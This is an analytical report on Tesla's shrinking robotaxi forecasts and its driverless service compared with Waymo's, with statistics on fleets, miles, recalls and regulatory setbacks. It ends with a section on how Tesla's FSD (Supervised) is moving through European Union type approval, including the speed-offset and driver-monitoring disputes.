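The biggest cut came in October 2025. In July, Musk had said that covering half the population was "at least our goal", according to NewsNation's *Tesla revenue drops but Musk points to robotaxi growth ahead*. Three months later, the goal was eight to ten metropolitan areas by the same deadline, subject to regulators' approval. TeslaMagz's *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call* lists Nevada, Florida and Arizona among the expected locations, in addition to Texas and California, where Tesla already operated. The ten largest US metropolitan areas have about 26% of the country's people, but the nine that Tesla listed in its April 2026 letter have only about 13%. Tesla therefore cut its goal by at least half, and more likely by about three quarters.

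The April 2026 goal covered more than twice as many states as the October one, though Tesla had another year to reach it.

Musk's January 2026 goal is the fairest comparison for the dozen-state goal because both had the same deadline. In January, he expected fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the United States, pending regulators' approval. If he was counting states, a dozen is 24%, just below that range, and he lowered the goal by roughly a third from the range's midpoint of about 19 states. If he was counting people, a dozen large states could have exceeded the January goal.

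Musk also sounded less sure in April than he had in January, moving from "we expect" to "we certainly hope". In January he had expected robotaxis to be in "dozens of major cities" by the end of 2026, a goal he didn't repeat on the April call.

News reports compared April's goal with the one from July 2025, which made the reduction look larger. The comparison fairly shows how far Musk's expectations had fallen in nine months, but most of that drop had happened by October.

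Musk also pushed back his forecast for robotaxi revenue. In April 2025, he said robotaxis would become material to Tesla's finances by the middle of 2026, Reuters noted. A year later, he expected that to happen in 2027.

### Scoring the dozen states

By December 4, Tesla had started driverless service in Texas and Florida, two of the dozen states in its goal, and had 27 days to add the other ten. At the annual meeting on December 3, Musk named only Las Vegas and Arizona as next. If both opened by New Year's Eve, Tesla would have four states.

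About 16% of Americans live in Texas or Florida, but most of them can't use the service. If all the driverless areas were as densely populated as the San Antonio service area, they would have about 6 million residents in total, less than 2% of the US population. Even if the other areas were twice as dense, the share would be under 4%.

The goal also covered unsupervised FSD in customers' cars, but Tesla didn't reach it that way either. In April, Musk guessed that those cars would get unsupervised FSD in the fourth quarter of 2026, but in October Elluswamy moved the date to "somewhere around Q2 next year", Lambert reported.

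This was at least the second delay in 15 months. In July 2025, Musk expected unsupervised FSD for personal use in some places by the end of that year, about five months away. Although the software improved a great deal, the forecast wait was no shorter in April 2026 or in October, at five to eight months each time.

Musk could still claim to have met the fourth-quarter date if Tesla delivers its first Cybercabs to private buyers in December, as planned, because those customers would own cars that drive unsupervised. The claim would be weak, since the investor who asked in April almost certainly meant the cars people already had. The deliveries also wouldn't help him meet the dozen-state target, because a private Cybercab works only inside the Robotaxi service areas.

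Musk also looks likely to miss a related target. In July 2025, he said "confidently" that owners would be able to add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet in 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that he described such a network again at the annual meeting, comparing it to Uber and Airbnb, but gave no starting date. He also warned an investor who wanted to own a Cybercab that passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in taxis.

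Counting states hides Tesla's progress. The number of cars on the Texas list grew about 33-fold between June and early December. Tesla could have met Musk's goal with two taxis in each of a dozen states, but having nearly 2,000 cars in Texas brings it closer to a useful taxi service.

### How analysts read the calls

Several Wall Street analysts said after the April call that the robotaxi rollout was behind schedule. William Blair's analysts wrote that it had been "far slower than expected." They also described the call as "low energy" and found Musk unusually "reserved and cautious" on his favorite subjects. Morgan Stanley's analysts, who had been optimistic about Tesla's self-driving plans, also found progress slower than investors had expected and thought this limited how far the shares could rise in the near term.

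Barclays analysts wrote that Tesla had only a "nominal number of driverless vehicles" and that investors were waiting for a more significant increase.

Others were more relaxed. Seth Goldstein of Morningstar thought Tesla was being careful because "the stakes are very high" and it didn't want to risk an incident. Garrett Nelson of CFRA Research said people who had followed the company for years knew that things happen on "Elon time." He expected investors to forgive missed expansion targets if Tesla could show in a few markets that the business was "scalable."

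Nelson's test fits the later evidence better than a count of states does, because Tesla has since added many cars in a few markets. Barclays had been waiting for that increase. But the business also has to cover its costs, and Tesla hasn't published enough to show whether its taxis do.

Tesla's shares were down more than 3% on the afternoon after the April call. They fell much further after the next call, on July 22. Reuters reported in *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) that Tesla had expanded to only a handful of other cities, in Texas and Florida, in the 13 months since the Austin launch.

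Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) crashes 12%, sheds $140B as Elon Musk’s ‘just trust me’* gave a different account of the July call, arguing that Musk had repeated promises he had been making for years and that investors had finally stopped believing him. It gave some good evidence that the service had stalled. Paid miles were flat at roughly 900,000 for the quarter. The active driverless fleet had shrunk to around 21 cars, an average of three or four in each of six cities, even as Tesla expanded to new ones.

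But the fall in Tesla's share price is weak evidence about Musk's credibility, because Tesla had also published poor financial results that day. Adjusted earnings were 33 cents a share, against the roughly 53 cents analysts expected, and the company had spent about $1.1 billion more cash than it brought in. S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* attributed a 13% drop to weak earnings and low cash. Veiga (2026), in *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit*, connected the lower profit to research spending. Electrek itself reported that the shares were already falling before Musk began to speak, so the call may have made the drop worse but can't have started it.

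### Lawsuits and regulators

In February 2023, investors sued Musk and Tesla for securities fraud, alleging that they had made misleading statements about when Teslas would drive themselves. A federal court in California dismissed the case in September 2024. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could try again.

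That ruling doesn't mean the forecasts were honest or reasonable, because a court can find a statement too vague to be fraud without deciding whether the speaker believed it. US law also gives companies considerable protection for predictions that come with proper warnings. This is one reason the April 2026 call opened with a reminder, recorded in Alvarez's transcript, that results "could differ materially".

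Claims about what a product can already do are legally riskier than targets. In August 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco allowed California buyers of the Full Self-Driving package to sue Tesla as a group. Their complaint cites Tesla's 2016 claim that its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving. The judge decided only that the buyers' cases were similar enough to be heard together, not that Tesla had misled them. Musk's April 2026 statement about Hardware 3 seems likely to help such buyers.

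In December 2025, the California DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law. Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars in the state by changing its marketing. The finding was about how Tesla described driver assistance to customers, so it doesn't settle whether Musk's forecasts to investors were also misleading.

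### Why the forecasts were wrong

Musk has partly acknowledged his record of missed targets. In July 2023, he said of another forecast, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." In October 2024, he said he tended to be "a little optimistic" about timing. In January 2025, he acknowledged his reputation as "the boy who cried wolf" on driverless cars, but said that this time there was a wolf, "and you can drive it." He was partly right, because Tesla started its robotaxi service that June.

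Optimism doesn't fully explain Musk's missed dates, because someone who knows his dates are always too early can add a year to the next one. Musk has instead hedged his predictions more. In February 2019, he said he was "certain" that the software would be complete that year and added, "That is not a question mark." By April 2026, he was introducing a date with "I'm just guessing here". The newer wording is more honest about the uncertainty, but the dates were still too early.

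Musk may keep setting early dates because he thinks they make people work harder. On the April call, he said Tesla had finished designing its next chip, AI5, ahead of time because the team had worked every weekend for six months, including holidays. Pressure can speed up a well-defined job like that, but it is less useful for finding rare driving errors, since engineers can't know in advance how many there are. It also wouldn't explain why he announces the dates to shareholders, since he could set them privately.

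Tesla benefits from announcing autonomy targets. Much of its market value depends on investors expecting a huge robotaxi business, and the promise of future autonomy helped sell FSD to customers years before the software could drive alone. Musk's 2025 pay plan also includes a million robotaxis among its goals.

Tesla's share price doesn't reliably rise when Musk makes a bold promise. The morning after he forecast in July 2025 that the robotaxi service would reach half the population, the shares opened 9% lower, according to Fortune (2025). He had also scrapped the company's guidance for the year and warned of difficult quarters, and the investor Gene Munster complained that he "wanted to hear more details" about how fast the service would grow. The shares also fell after the more cautious calls of April and July 2026. Other news could explain each of the three drops. Years of promises may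 have raised the price gradually, but three trading days are too few to show that. An incentive to exaggerate also doesn't prove that Musk disbelieved what he said.

In June 2016, Musk called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem." But he understood the central difficulty by May 2017, when he explained that software working 99.9% of the time would not be good enough, because nobody should sleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. He later called the work of closing that gap the "march of nines," and he badly underestimated how long it would take.

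When an investor asked on the April call how many Optimus robots Tesla would be making by the end of the year, Musk declined to give a number. He said it was "literally impossible to predict" because the product had 10,000 new parts and the slowest one would set the pace. A few minutes later, he predicted how many states would have the robotaxi service, which also depended on rare software faults, state regulators and an unfinished version of the software.

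Real concern about injuries explains some of the slow rollout. Goldstein found this explanation convincing, and Tesla did start with very few cars in each city. But Musk was already saying "we are being very cautious" in July 2025, on the same call where he forecast service for half the population. He knew about the caution when he set that goal, so it can explain why Tesla missed the goal but not why he chose it.

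Tesla missed its dates mainly because reliable driving took longer than Musk thought, and partly because the company wouldn't remove the human from many cars before the software was ready. Musk's public statements don't reveal whether he set those dates out of optimism, commercial interest or both, but Tesla's internal schedules could. He was probably just wrong if Tesla's engineers were planning for the dates he gave investors, but his forecasts would be much harder to defend if he knew they were planning for much later ones.

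## How Tesla's driverless service compares with Waymo's

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Google started it as a research project in 2009. In October 2020, Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, more than five years before Tesla removed the safety monitor from its first cars in Austin. Most of Waymo's cars are Jaguar I-Paces, electric SUVs that still have steering wheels. Waymo is also adding the Ojai, an electric van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, which it opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

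### The two services in April and in late 2026

On April 29, a week after Tesla's earnings call, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Waymo had passed 500,000 driverless rides a week. It operated in 11 US cities and had started service in six of them that year (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). Tesla didn't say how many driverless cars it had that month, but Robotaxi Tracker had found about a dozen in Austin and two in Houston.

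Waymo doesn't regularly publish its fleet size either, but it has to state how many vehicles a recall covers. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting website, took counts of 3,871 and 4,488 from Waymo's June and November recall filings. By Alphabet's October earnings call, Waymo had driven more than 300 million driverless miles and was in 15 cities, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings*. Waymo's service areas come from a Bloomberg list reproduced in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month* (2026). The April area is a rough estimate that adds up the areas on September maps for the cities Waymo already served in April.

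| Measure | Tesla, April 2026 | Waymo, April 2026 | Tesla, latest | Waymo, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with driverless service | 3 | 11 | 8 (December 4) | 15 (October) |
| Vehicles | About 14, plus those in Dallas | 3,871 (June) | 1,958 registered in Texas (December 4) | 4,488 (November) |
| Paid rides a week | Not published | Over 500,000 | Not published | Over 500,000 (November 17) |
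| Total driverless miles | Not published; 380,000 by July 22 | 220 million (end of March) | Over 10 million (December 3) | Over 300 million (October) |
| Service area (square miles) | At most about 290 | Perhaps 1,400 | 1,620 (early December) | At least 1,590 (September 1) |

The size of Waymo's lead depends on the measure. At the latest count, Waymo had 2.3 times as many vehicles as Tesla had registered in Texas and roughly 30 times as many driverless miles, but their service areas were about equal. In the spring, Waymo had about 250 times as many driverless cars as Tesla, so Tesla has closed most of that gap in less than eight months.

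### What the totals hide

A city with two cars counts the same as one with 1,200. Tesla gets to eight cities by counting Fort Worth separately from Dallas. Waymo may do the same with San José and San Francisco, because Herger's list has 14 entries and reaches 15 only if those two count separately. Waymo operates in all of Tesla's driverless cities except Fort Worth.

The vehicle counts measure different things. A recall can include cars being tested or repaired. The Texas list includes cars that may not yet carry passengers, and it omits Tesla's cars in Florida.

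Waymo's published ride figure has hardly changed since March. Alphabet gave no weekly number on its July or October calls, and a Waymo spokesperson said on November 17 only that it was handling "over half a million trips each week". FutureSearch thinks the actual number was between 550,000 and 700,000, mainly because Waymo's weekly driverless mileage had risen from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by November 24.

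However, more miles don't always mean more rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the figures Waymo reports to the state, which show that it drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Its cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or that cars were preparing for new areas, but the data don't show which. Tesla's driverless total also includes empty miles, and Tesla hasn't said how many.

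Waymo's total of 300 million miles is also out of date. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Even at the spring pace of 3.9 million miles a week, it would have passed 350 million by the end of November.

Service area is the least useful of the five measures because a company can expand it without adding cars. If Tesla's claim of 10 million miles is right, its cars drove about 1.1 million miles a week in the six weeks before December 3, while Waymo's cars drove five or six times as many over a similar area.

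### Tesla's lead in Texas

Musk announced in October that Tesla had beaten Waymo in Austin, writing on X, "It was never a real contest." Robotaxi Tracker had published a chart showing that Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor in the week ending October 18, while Waymo averaged 406,000 a week.

Lambert pointed out that the chart compared Tesla's latest week with Waymo's average for April through June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Nationally, Waymo led by seven to one in the same chart, with 3.9 million miles a week against Tesla's 558,000. That ratio also relies on Waymo's older figure, so Waymo's actual lead in October was probably larger. Tesla did more than three quarters of its driverless driving in Austin that week. Waymo drove more in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did across its whole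 network.

Tesla then passed Waymo on the state's list of registered vehicles on November 10, by 1,302 to 1,297. When the list first appeared about five months earlier, it had 577 Waymos and 42 Teslas. Avride, a much lesser-known developer, had more than Tesla, with 317, according to *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026), a Serbian report. Waymo regained the lead within days. On November 17, Tesla registered 201 cars at once and moved ahead again, by 1,507 to 1,321, IT之家 reported. Tesla had 1,958 by December 4.

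The list probably overstates Waymo's Texas service as well as Tesla's. Waymo's Texas registrations rose by 744 between June and mid-November, but the number of vehicles covered by its national recalls rose by only 617. Waymo probably moved some cars to Texas from other states, or registered cars there before it needed them. In September, Herger's list showed roughly 500 cars in service across Waymo's four Texas cities.

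Texas is also Tesla's best state. Waymo does most of its business in California, where it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September and where Tesla has no driverless service. The crossing on November 10 is good evidence that Tesla can add cars to the authorized list faster than Waymo can, but it doesn't show that Tesla carries more passengers, even in Texas.

### How busy each car is

Dividing Waymo's weekly rides by seven and then by its number of cars gives an estimate of daily rides per car. At 500,000 weekly rides, the estimate is about 18 with the June fleet of 3,871 cars and 16 with the November fleet of 4,488. If FutureSearch's range for weekly rides is right, the estimate with the November fleet is between 18 and 22.

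As a separate check, the California data put Waymo's rides there at 1,528,823 in September, or about 51,000 a day. Herger's list has more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, plus a few dozen in San Diego, so each car averaged at most about 24 rides a day. Cars in Waymo's newer cities are probably less busy.

Herger suggests a much higher national total of around 4 million rides a month, based on 1.4 million in the Bay Area. Each of Waymo's 1,200 cars there would have to give 39 rides a day, or one every 37 minutes around the clock. The 1.4 million figure more likely covers all of California, since it is close to the state's September record.

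Nobody outside Tesla can do the same calculation for its service. Tesla would have to publish how many paid rides its cars gave without a monitor in a particular week, and how many cars were in driverless service on an average day that week, including those in Florida. Its paid miles include rides supervised by a human, and nobody can tell from its driverless miles how many trips they covered.

Mileage allows a rough comparison of the two services. Tesla's cars drove 558,000 driverless miles in the week ending October 18, and it had 811 cars on the Texas list three days later. That is at most 98 miles a day for each registered car, against about 144 for a Waymo in the second quarter. Waymo's California cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride, including empty miles. If Tesla's did the same, each registered car gave about 12 rides a day. But Tesla's trips may be longer or shorter than Waymo's,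 and some of the 811 cars may not have been carrying passengers.

### Zoox and the Chinese services

Amazon's Zoox is far smaller than either company. It began charging for rides in Las Vegas only in August 2026, and its federal exemption limits how many cars it can add. The closest match for Waymo is in China, where the search company Baidu said its Apollo Go service was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week in the fall of 2025. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had roughly 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026, though some had a person at the wheel. These services have probably grown since then.

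### Waymo's plan: add cars and cut costs

Waymo started with expensive cars in small areas and expanded after it could run them without drivers. It now has to make the service cheaper and much larger. Tesla could already build cars cheaply and in large numbers, but it still has to show that they can drive themselves reliably in many places.

The best evidence for Waymo's approach is that customers pay for more than half a million rides a week. Waymo also has a safety record long enough to study. The company calculates that over 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had.

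In August, Waymo called the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches it. Waymo didn't name Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took the remark as aimed at FSD. The comparison fits Tesla's years of missed dates well. But a prediction that Tesla would never achieve driverless operation would already have been wrong, because Tesla had driverless cars in six cities by then.

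Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in February that the company would exceed 1 million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). FutureSearch, however, expects the next figure Alphabet reports, in early 2027, to be around 650,000.

Waymo's fleet is also growing more slowly than the company reportedly wants. The news site Semafor reported that Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Waymo added about four cars a day between the June and November recalls, and it would have to add 38 a day to grow from 4,488 to 20,000 by the end of 2027.

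Waymo can probably afford the cars. At around $70,000 each, another 15,500 would cost about $1.1 billion. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Running the service is the greater expense. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. If the whole loss were Waymo's and it gave 500,000 rides a week, it would be losing about $315 on each ride. The real figure is lower, because other businesses contributed to the loss and Waymo probably gave more rides than that. Much of the spending also goes into future cities and technology, but cheaper cars alone won't eliminate a loss that large.

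### Waymo's setbacks

Waymo has also kept finding new faults as it has grown. In late 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December to update their software. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board kept their inquiries open after reports of further violations.

The same month, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the staff couldn't keep up. Cars stopped in intersections and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

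A large fleet needs frequent remote help even on ordinary days. In California, Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or 4.9 times for every 1,000 miles. Tesla's cars have recently driven about 1.1 million miles a week, so at the same rate they would need help more than 5,000 times a week. Tesla hasn't published its rate.

Freeways have caused Waymo the most trouble. It stopped using them in the spring of 2026 and began returning at the end of July. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Its weekly rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then reached a record in September, after the cars had returned to freeways. Hubbard thinks the freeway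 pause may explain the dip.

On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, saying that three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The agency called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide within a week.

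Waymo then filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo called the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and said the closed-lane fault had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

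These setbacks weaken the claim that Waymo has finished proving its technology. They are also bad news for Tesla, because Waymo was still discovering serious faults after more than 270 million driverless miles, and Tesla has driven about 10 million. Tesla may have similar faults that haven't shown up yet. It has also avoided the regulator that imposed the freeway ban, because it hasn't applied to carry passengers without drivers in California.

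### Tesla's plan: cheap cars first

Tesla's best evidence is how fast it has grown. Between October 21 and December 4, it registered about 18 Cybercabs a day in Texas, more than four times the rate at which Waymo's recalled fleet grew from June to November. By its own count, Tesla passed 10 million driverless miles in just over ten months. Waymo had driven only 7.1 million by October 2023, three years after it opened driverless rides to the public. The comparison favors Tesla because it started later, with better computers and with laws that other companies had already helped to test, but Waymo's early pace clearly wasn't the fastest possible.

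Tesla has had less success expanding everywhere at once. Musk used to call its software "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city approach, but by the July earnings call Tesla was also opening one city at a time. Moravy said regulations differed between cities, and Taneja, the finance chief, said Tesla wanted to sort out "different kinks" in a small fleet first, Reuters reported. When Langan of Wells Fargo asked why the fleet was still "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds", Elluswamy replied that even a few vehicles could cover a lot of miles.

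Tesla has since answered Langan's question by registering nearly 2,000 cars, but at 1.1 million miles a week, it would still need more than six years to cover the 350 million miles that Waymo has probably driven. It could get there much sooner if its fleet keeps growing, but only if the new cars carry passengers instead of sitting in parking lots.

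## Tesla's effort to win approval in the European Union

Tesla has applied for European Union approval of FSD (Supervised), which leaves the driver responsible. Even full approval would not let Tesla run driverless robotaxis in Europe.

By early December 2026, the Netherlands and at least nine other member states had allowed the software on their roads. Governments may vote on December 15 on whether to allow it in all 27.

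### How one country's approval can spread

A carmaker in the EU needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell a new model or an important new system. Tesla uses RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components. Other member states normally have to accept such an approval.

FSD couldn't get an ordinary approval because some of its functions go beyond the existing rules. The closest is UN Regulation 171, an international driver-assistance standard that the EU applies. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains the main differences between FSD and the regulation.

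| Feature | Current rules | FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | Possible on motorways | Also possible in cities and on rural roads |
| Choice of speed | No adapting to traffic when the limit is unclear | Can adapt to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain |
| Software | Rules assume separate systems for separate functions | One end-to-end system |

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, wrote in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that FSD also seemed to exceed what planned amendments to Regulation 171 would allow. ETSC had already criticized those amendments as too permissive.

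RDW could approve the remaining functions only through an exemption for new technology, Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858. The text, in *CHAPTER VII NEW TECHNOLOGIES OR NEW CONCEPTS*, sets out the following procedure:

1. The manufacturer tells a national authority which rules its technology breaks and why. It must present test results showing that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require.
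2. The authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It sends the file to the European Commission and the other member states.
3. Other countries may accept the provisional approval one at a time, by writing to the authority that granted it.
4. The Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it. If they approve, the technology can be used throughout the Union for at least 36 months.
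5. The Commission must then start updating the ordinary rules to cover the technology.

Traficom expects the update to take about two years. Tesla's effort would then also open the market to its competitors, because every manufacturer could use the same technology without an exemption.

The procedure isn't new. RDW notes that Ford used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

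### Who votes, and what happens if they say no

Representatives of the member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. A Commission official chairs the committee but can't vote, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 states, which together must have at least 65% of the EU's population.

Large countries therefore matter a great deal, but it takes at least four states to block a proposal by population alone. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's people, yet the other 24 states could still outvote them.

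If the proposal doesn't win a qualified majority, the Commission can't adopt it, even if there is no qualified majority against it. *CHAPTER XVI DELEGATED AND IMPLEMENTING POWERS* (2020) contains this stricter rule for vehicle approvals. The Commission could then submit an amended proposal within two months or go to an appeal committee within one. If the appeal committee also failed to reach a qualified majority for or against, the Commission could approve FSD.

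Accounts differ on whether existing national approvals would remain valid after a failed vote. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says that a rejection would invalidate them. In November 2025, RDW said that without a majority, the Dutch exemption would remain valid and other countries could still adopt it.

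The law seems to support RDW if the proposal merely falls short of the 15 votes needed for approval, because that is not a formal refusal. The provisional approval ends six months after the Commission formally refuses authorization, and a refusal has to go through the same committee. Even after a refusal, countries that had accepted the approval could still register cars built under it.

### What RDW tested and required

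RDW spent more than 18 months on the application. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the agency and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, some of it in busy cities and extreme weather. The agency also used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven in Europe with FSD, compared test cars running the software with recent Teslas that didn't have it, and had its data experts review Tesla's statistics.

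This is a much closer official check than a new car gets before sale in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

The approval depends heavily on monitoring the driver. Sensors check that drivers are watching the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel, though they don't have to hold it. Inattentive drivers get warnings, and those who keep ignoring the road temporarily lose access to the system. RDW also required Tesla to report on the system monthly instead of yearly.

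After a debate in the Dutch parliament on June 16, RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometers since the approval "without any relevant incidents." That averages about 600 kilometers per car over roughly ten weeks, so the total probably counts only the distance driven with the software on. RDW doesn't explain what counts as a relevant incident. At the US death rate, ordinary drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths over that distance, so the absence of reported incidents is almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

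RDW also softened its safety claim. In April, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", crediting the strict monitoring. By June, it was calling the system "at least as safe", which is all that Article 39 requires. GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time* reports Tesla's much stronger claim that collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometer with FSD than with manual driving alone.

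### How the European version differs

RDW says the American and European versions of FSD are "NOT comparable", because they use different software and offer different functions. That means neither American crashes nor the billions of miles driven by American customers are enough to show whether the European version is safe.

The US and European versions differ most clearly in how fast the cars may go. The US version has a "Mad Max" mode that sometimes drives far above the speed limit, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. The European version originally let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the detected limit, but Tesla has since agreed to a much lower cap.

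The approval also covers only cars with the newer AI4 computer. Traficom said in June that Tesla had not started a similar procedure for older cars, so European owners with Hardware 3 would not benefit from a favorable vote.

### A year of missed dates

Tesla began publicizing dates well before RDW reached a decision. In November 2025, it asked drivers on X to thank the agency for a schedule that pointed to February 2026. RDW replied that Tesla was due to demonstrate in February that the system met the requirements, and that it didn't yet know whether the company would succeed. It also asked Tesla's fans to stop contacting its customer service.

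In March, Tesla forecast a Dutch decision by April 10 and possible EU-wide approval during the summer (Sterling, 2026). RDW approved the system on April 10. By April 13, it had notified the Commission that it would seek EU-wide approval, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026).

On April 22, Tesla told investors that it expected EU-wide approval in the second quarter, slightly sooner than it had suggested a month before. That left less than ten weeks for governments to study the Dutch file and vote. They reviewed it in Brussels in May but didn't vote before the quarter ended.

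Individual countries moved faster. Lithuania recognized the Dutch approval first, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium and Denmark had joined them by June 12. Croatia, Slovenia, Czechia and Slovakia recognized it later, and by the time of its third-quarter report, Tesla offered FSD in nine EU countries. In October, Latvia became the tenth to approve it, as 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) reported.

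Those ten countries have only about 14% of the EU's population, so winning them over one at a time did not show that Tesla could win the vote.

In June, Traficom expected the vote in October. The agenda for October 6 instead set aside 25 minutes for further discussion, according to *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026). The next meeting moved from December 1 to December 7 and then to December 15. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the draft agenda for that meeting was the first to mention a possible vote. The Commission gave no reason for the changes.

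### Speeding

The speed setting drew some of the strongest objections. On a street with a limit of 50 kilometers an hour, an offset of 50% would let the car drive at 75. At that speed it has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy in a crash as it would at 50, and needs about 2.25 times the distance to brake. The car wouldn't always drive at the chosen maximum, but the setting made deliberate speeding possible.

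Tesla justified the offset to Traficom by saying that the car sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise go too slowly, and that a car that strictly obeys the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. The misreading is also an argument against the system. A Belgian safety group found that FSD often exceeded speed limits and tried to overtake cyclists where this is illegal, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

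After talks with Tesla in September, Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, agreed to a compromise in which Germany would support EU approval with the speed offset capped at 10%, on the grounds that slightly exceeding the limit can help traffic flow. RDW approved that cap on November 3. The offset now also resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car, and other speed-related functions are off by default.

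The new cap deals with most of the deliberate speeding but not with misread signs, because the car calculates the 10% from the limit it has detected. If it reads 70 on a street where the limit is 50, it can still drive at 77. The cap also doesn't meet ETSC's original demand. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) had asked governments to reject the offset and another speed function altogether.

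### Driver attention

The system relies on a human to correct its mistakes. Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at Traficom, called the driver's monitoring and intervention its "primary means of risk management." But Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British company that assesses vehicle technology, warned in Dhahran Auto's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving approved for public roads in The Netherlands* that long periods of uneventful driving can create a false sense of security and make it difficult to step in when necessary.

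Traficom raised the problem that a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first move them to it, while the wheel may be turning and the driver still has to watch traffic. Some Teslas also have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. At 80 kilometers an hour, the car travels another 22 meters for each extra second before the driver takes control.

RDW responds that the monitoring system makes it impossible to read a newspaper while driving. There are reasons to doubt how well such monitoring works. In September, a US congressman asked NHTSA about it after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel, as Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. Those cars ran different software, so the videos don't show that European monitoring fails. Still, Tesla tightened the European monitoring after pressure from France, Germany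 and others, so it evidently had room to improve.

### The name

EVMagz, citing Reuters, reported that officials in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway had questioned whether the name "Full Self-Driving" misleads drivers, even with "Supervised" after it. Norway isn't in the EU and has no vote. Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, RDW's head of type approvals, told Reuters in April that the product was driver assistance, despite its name. Germany also objected to the name.

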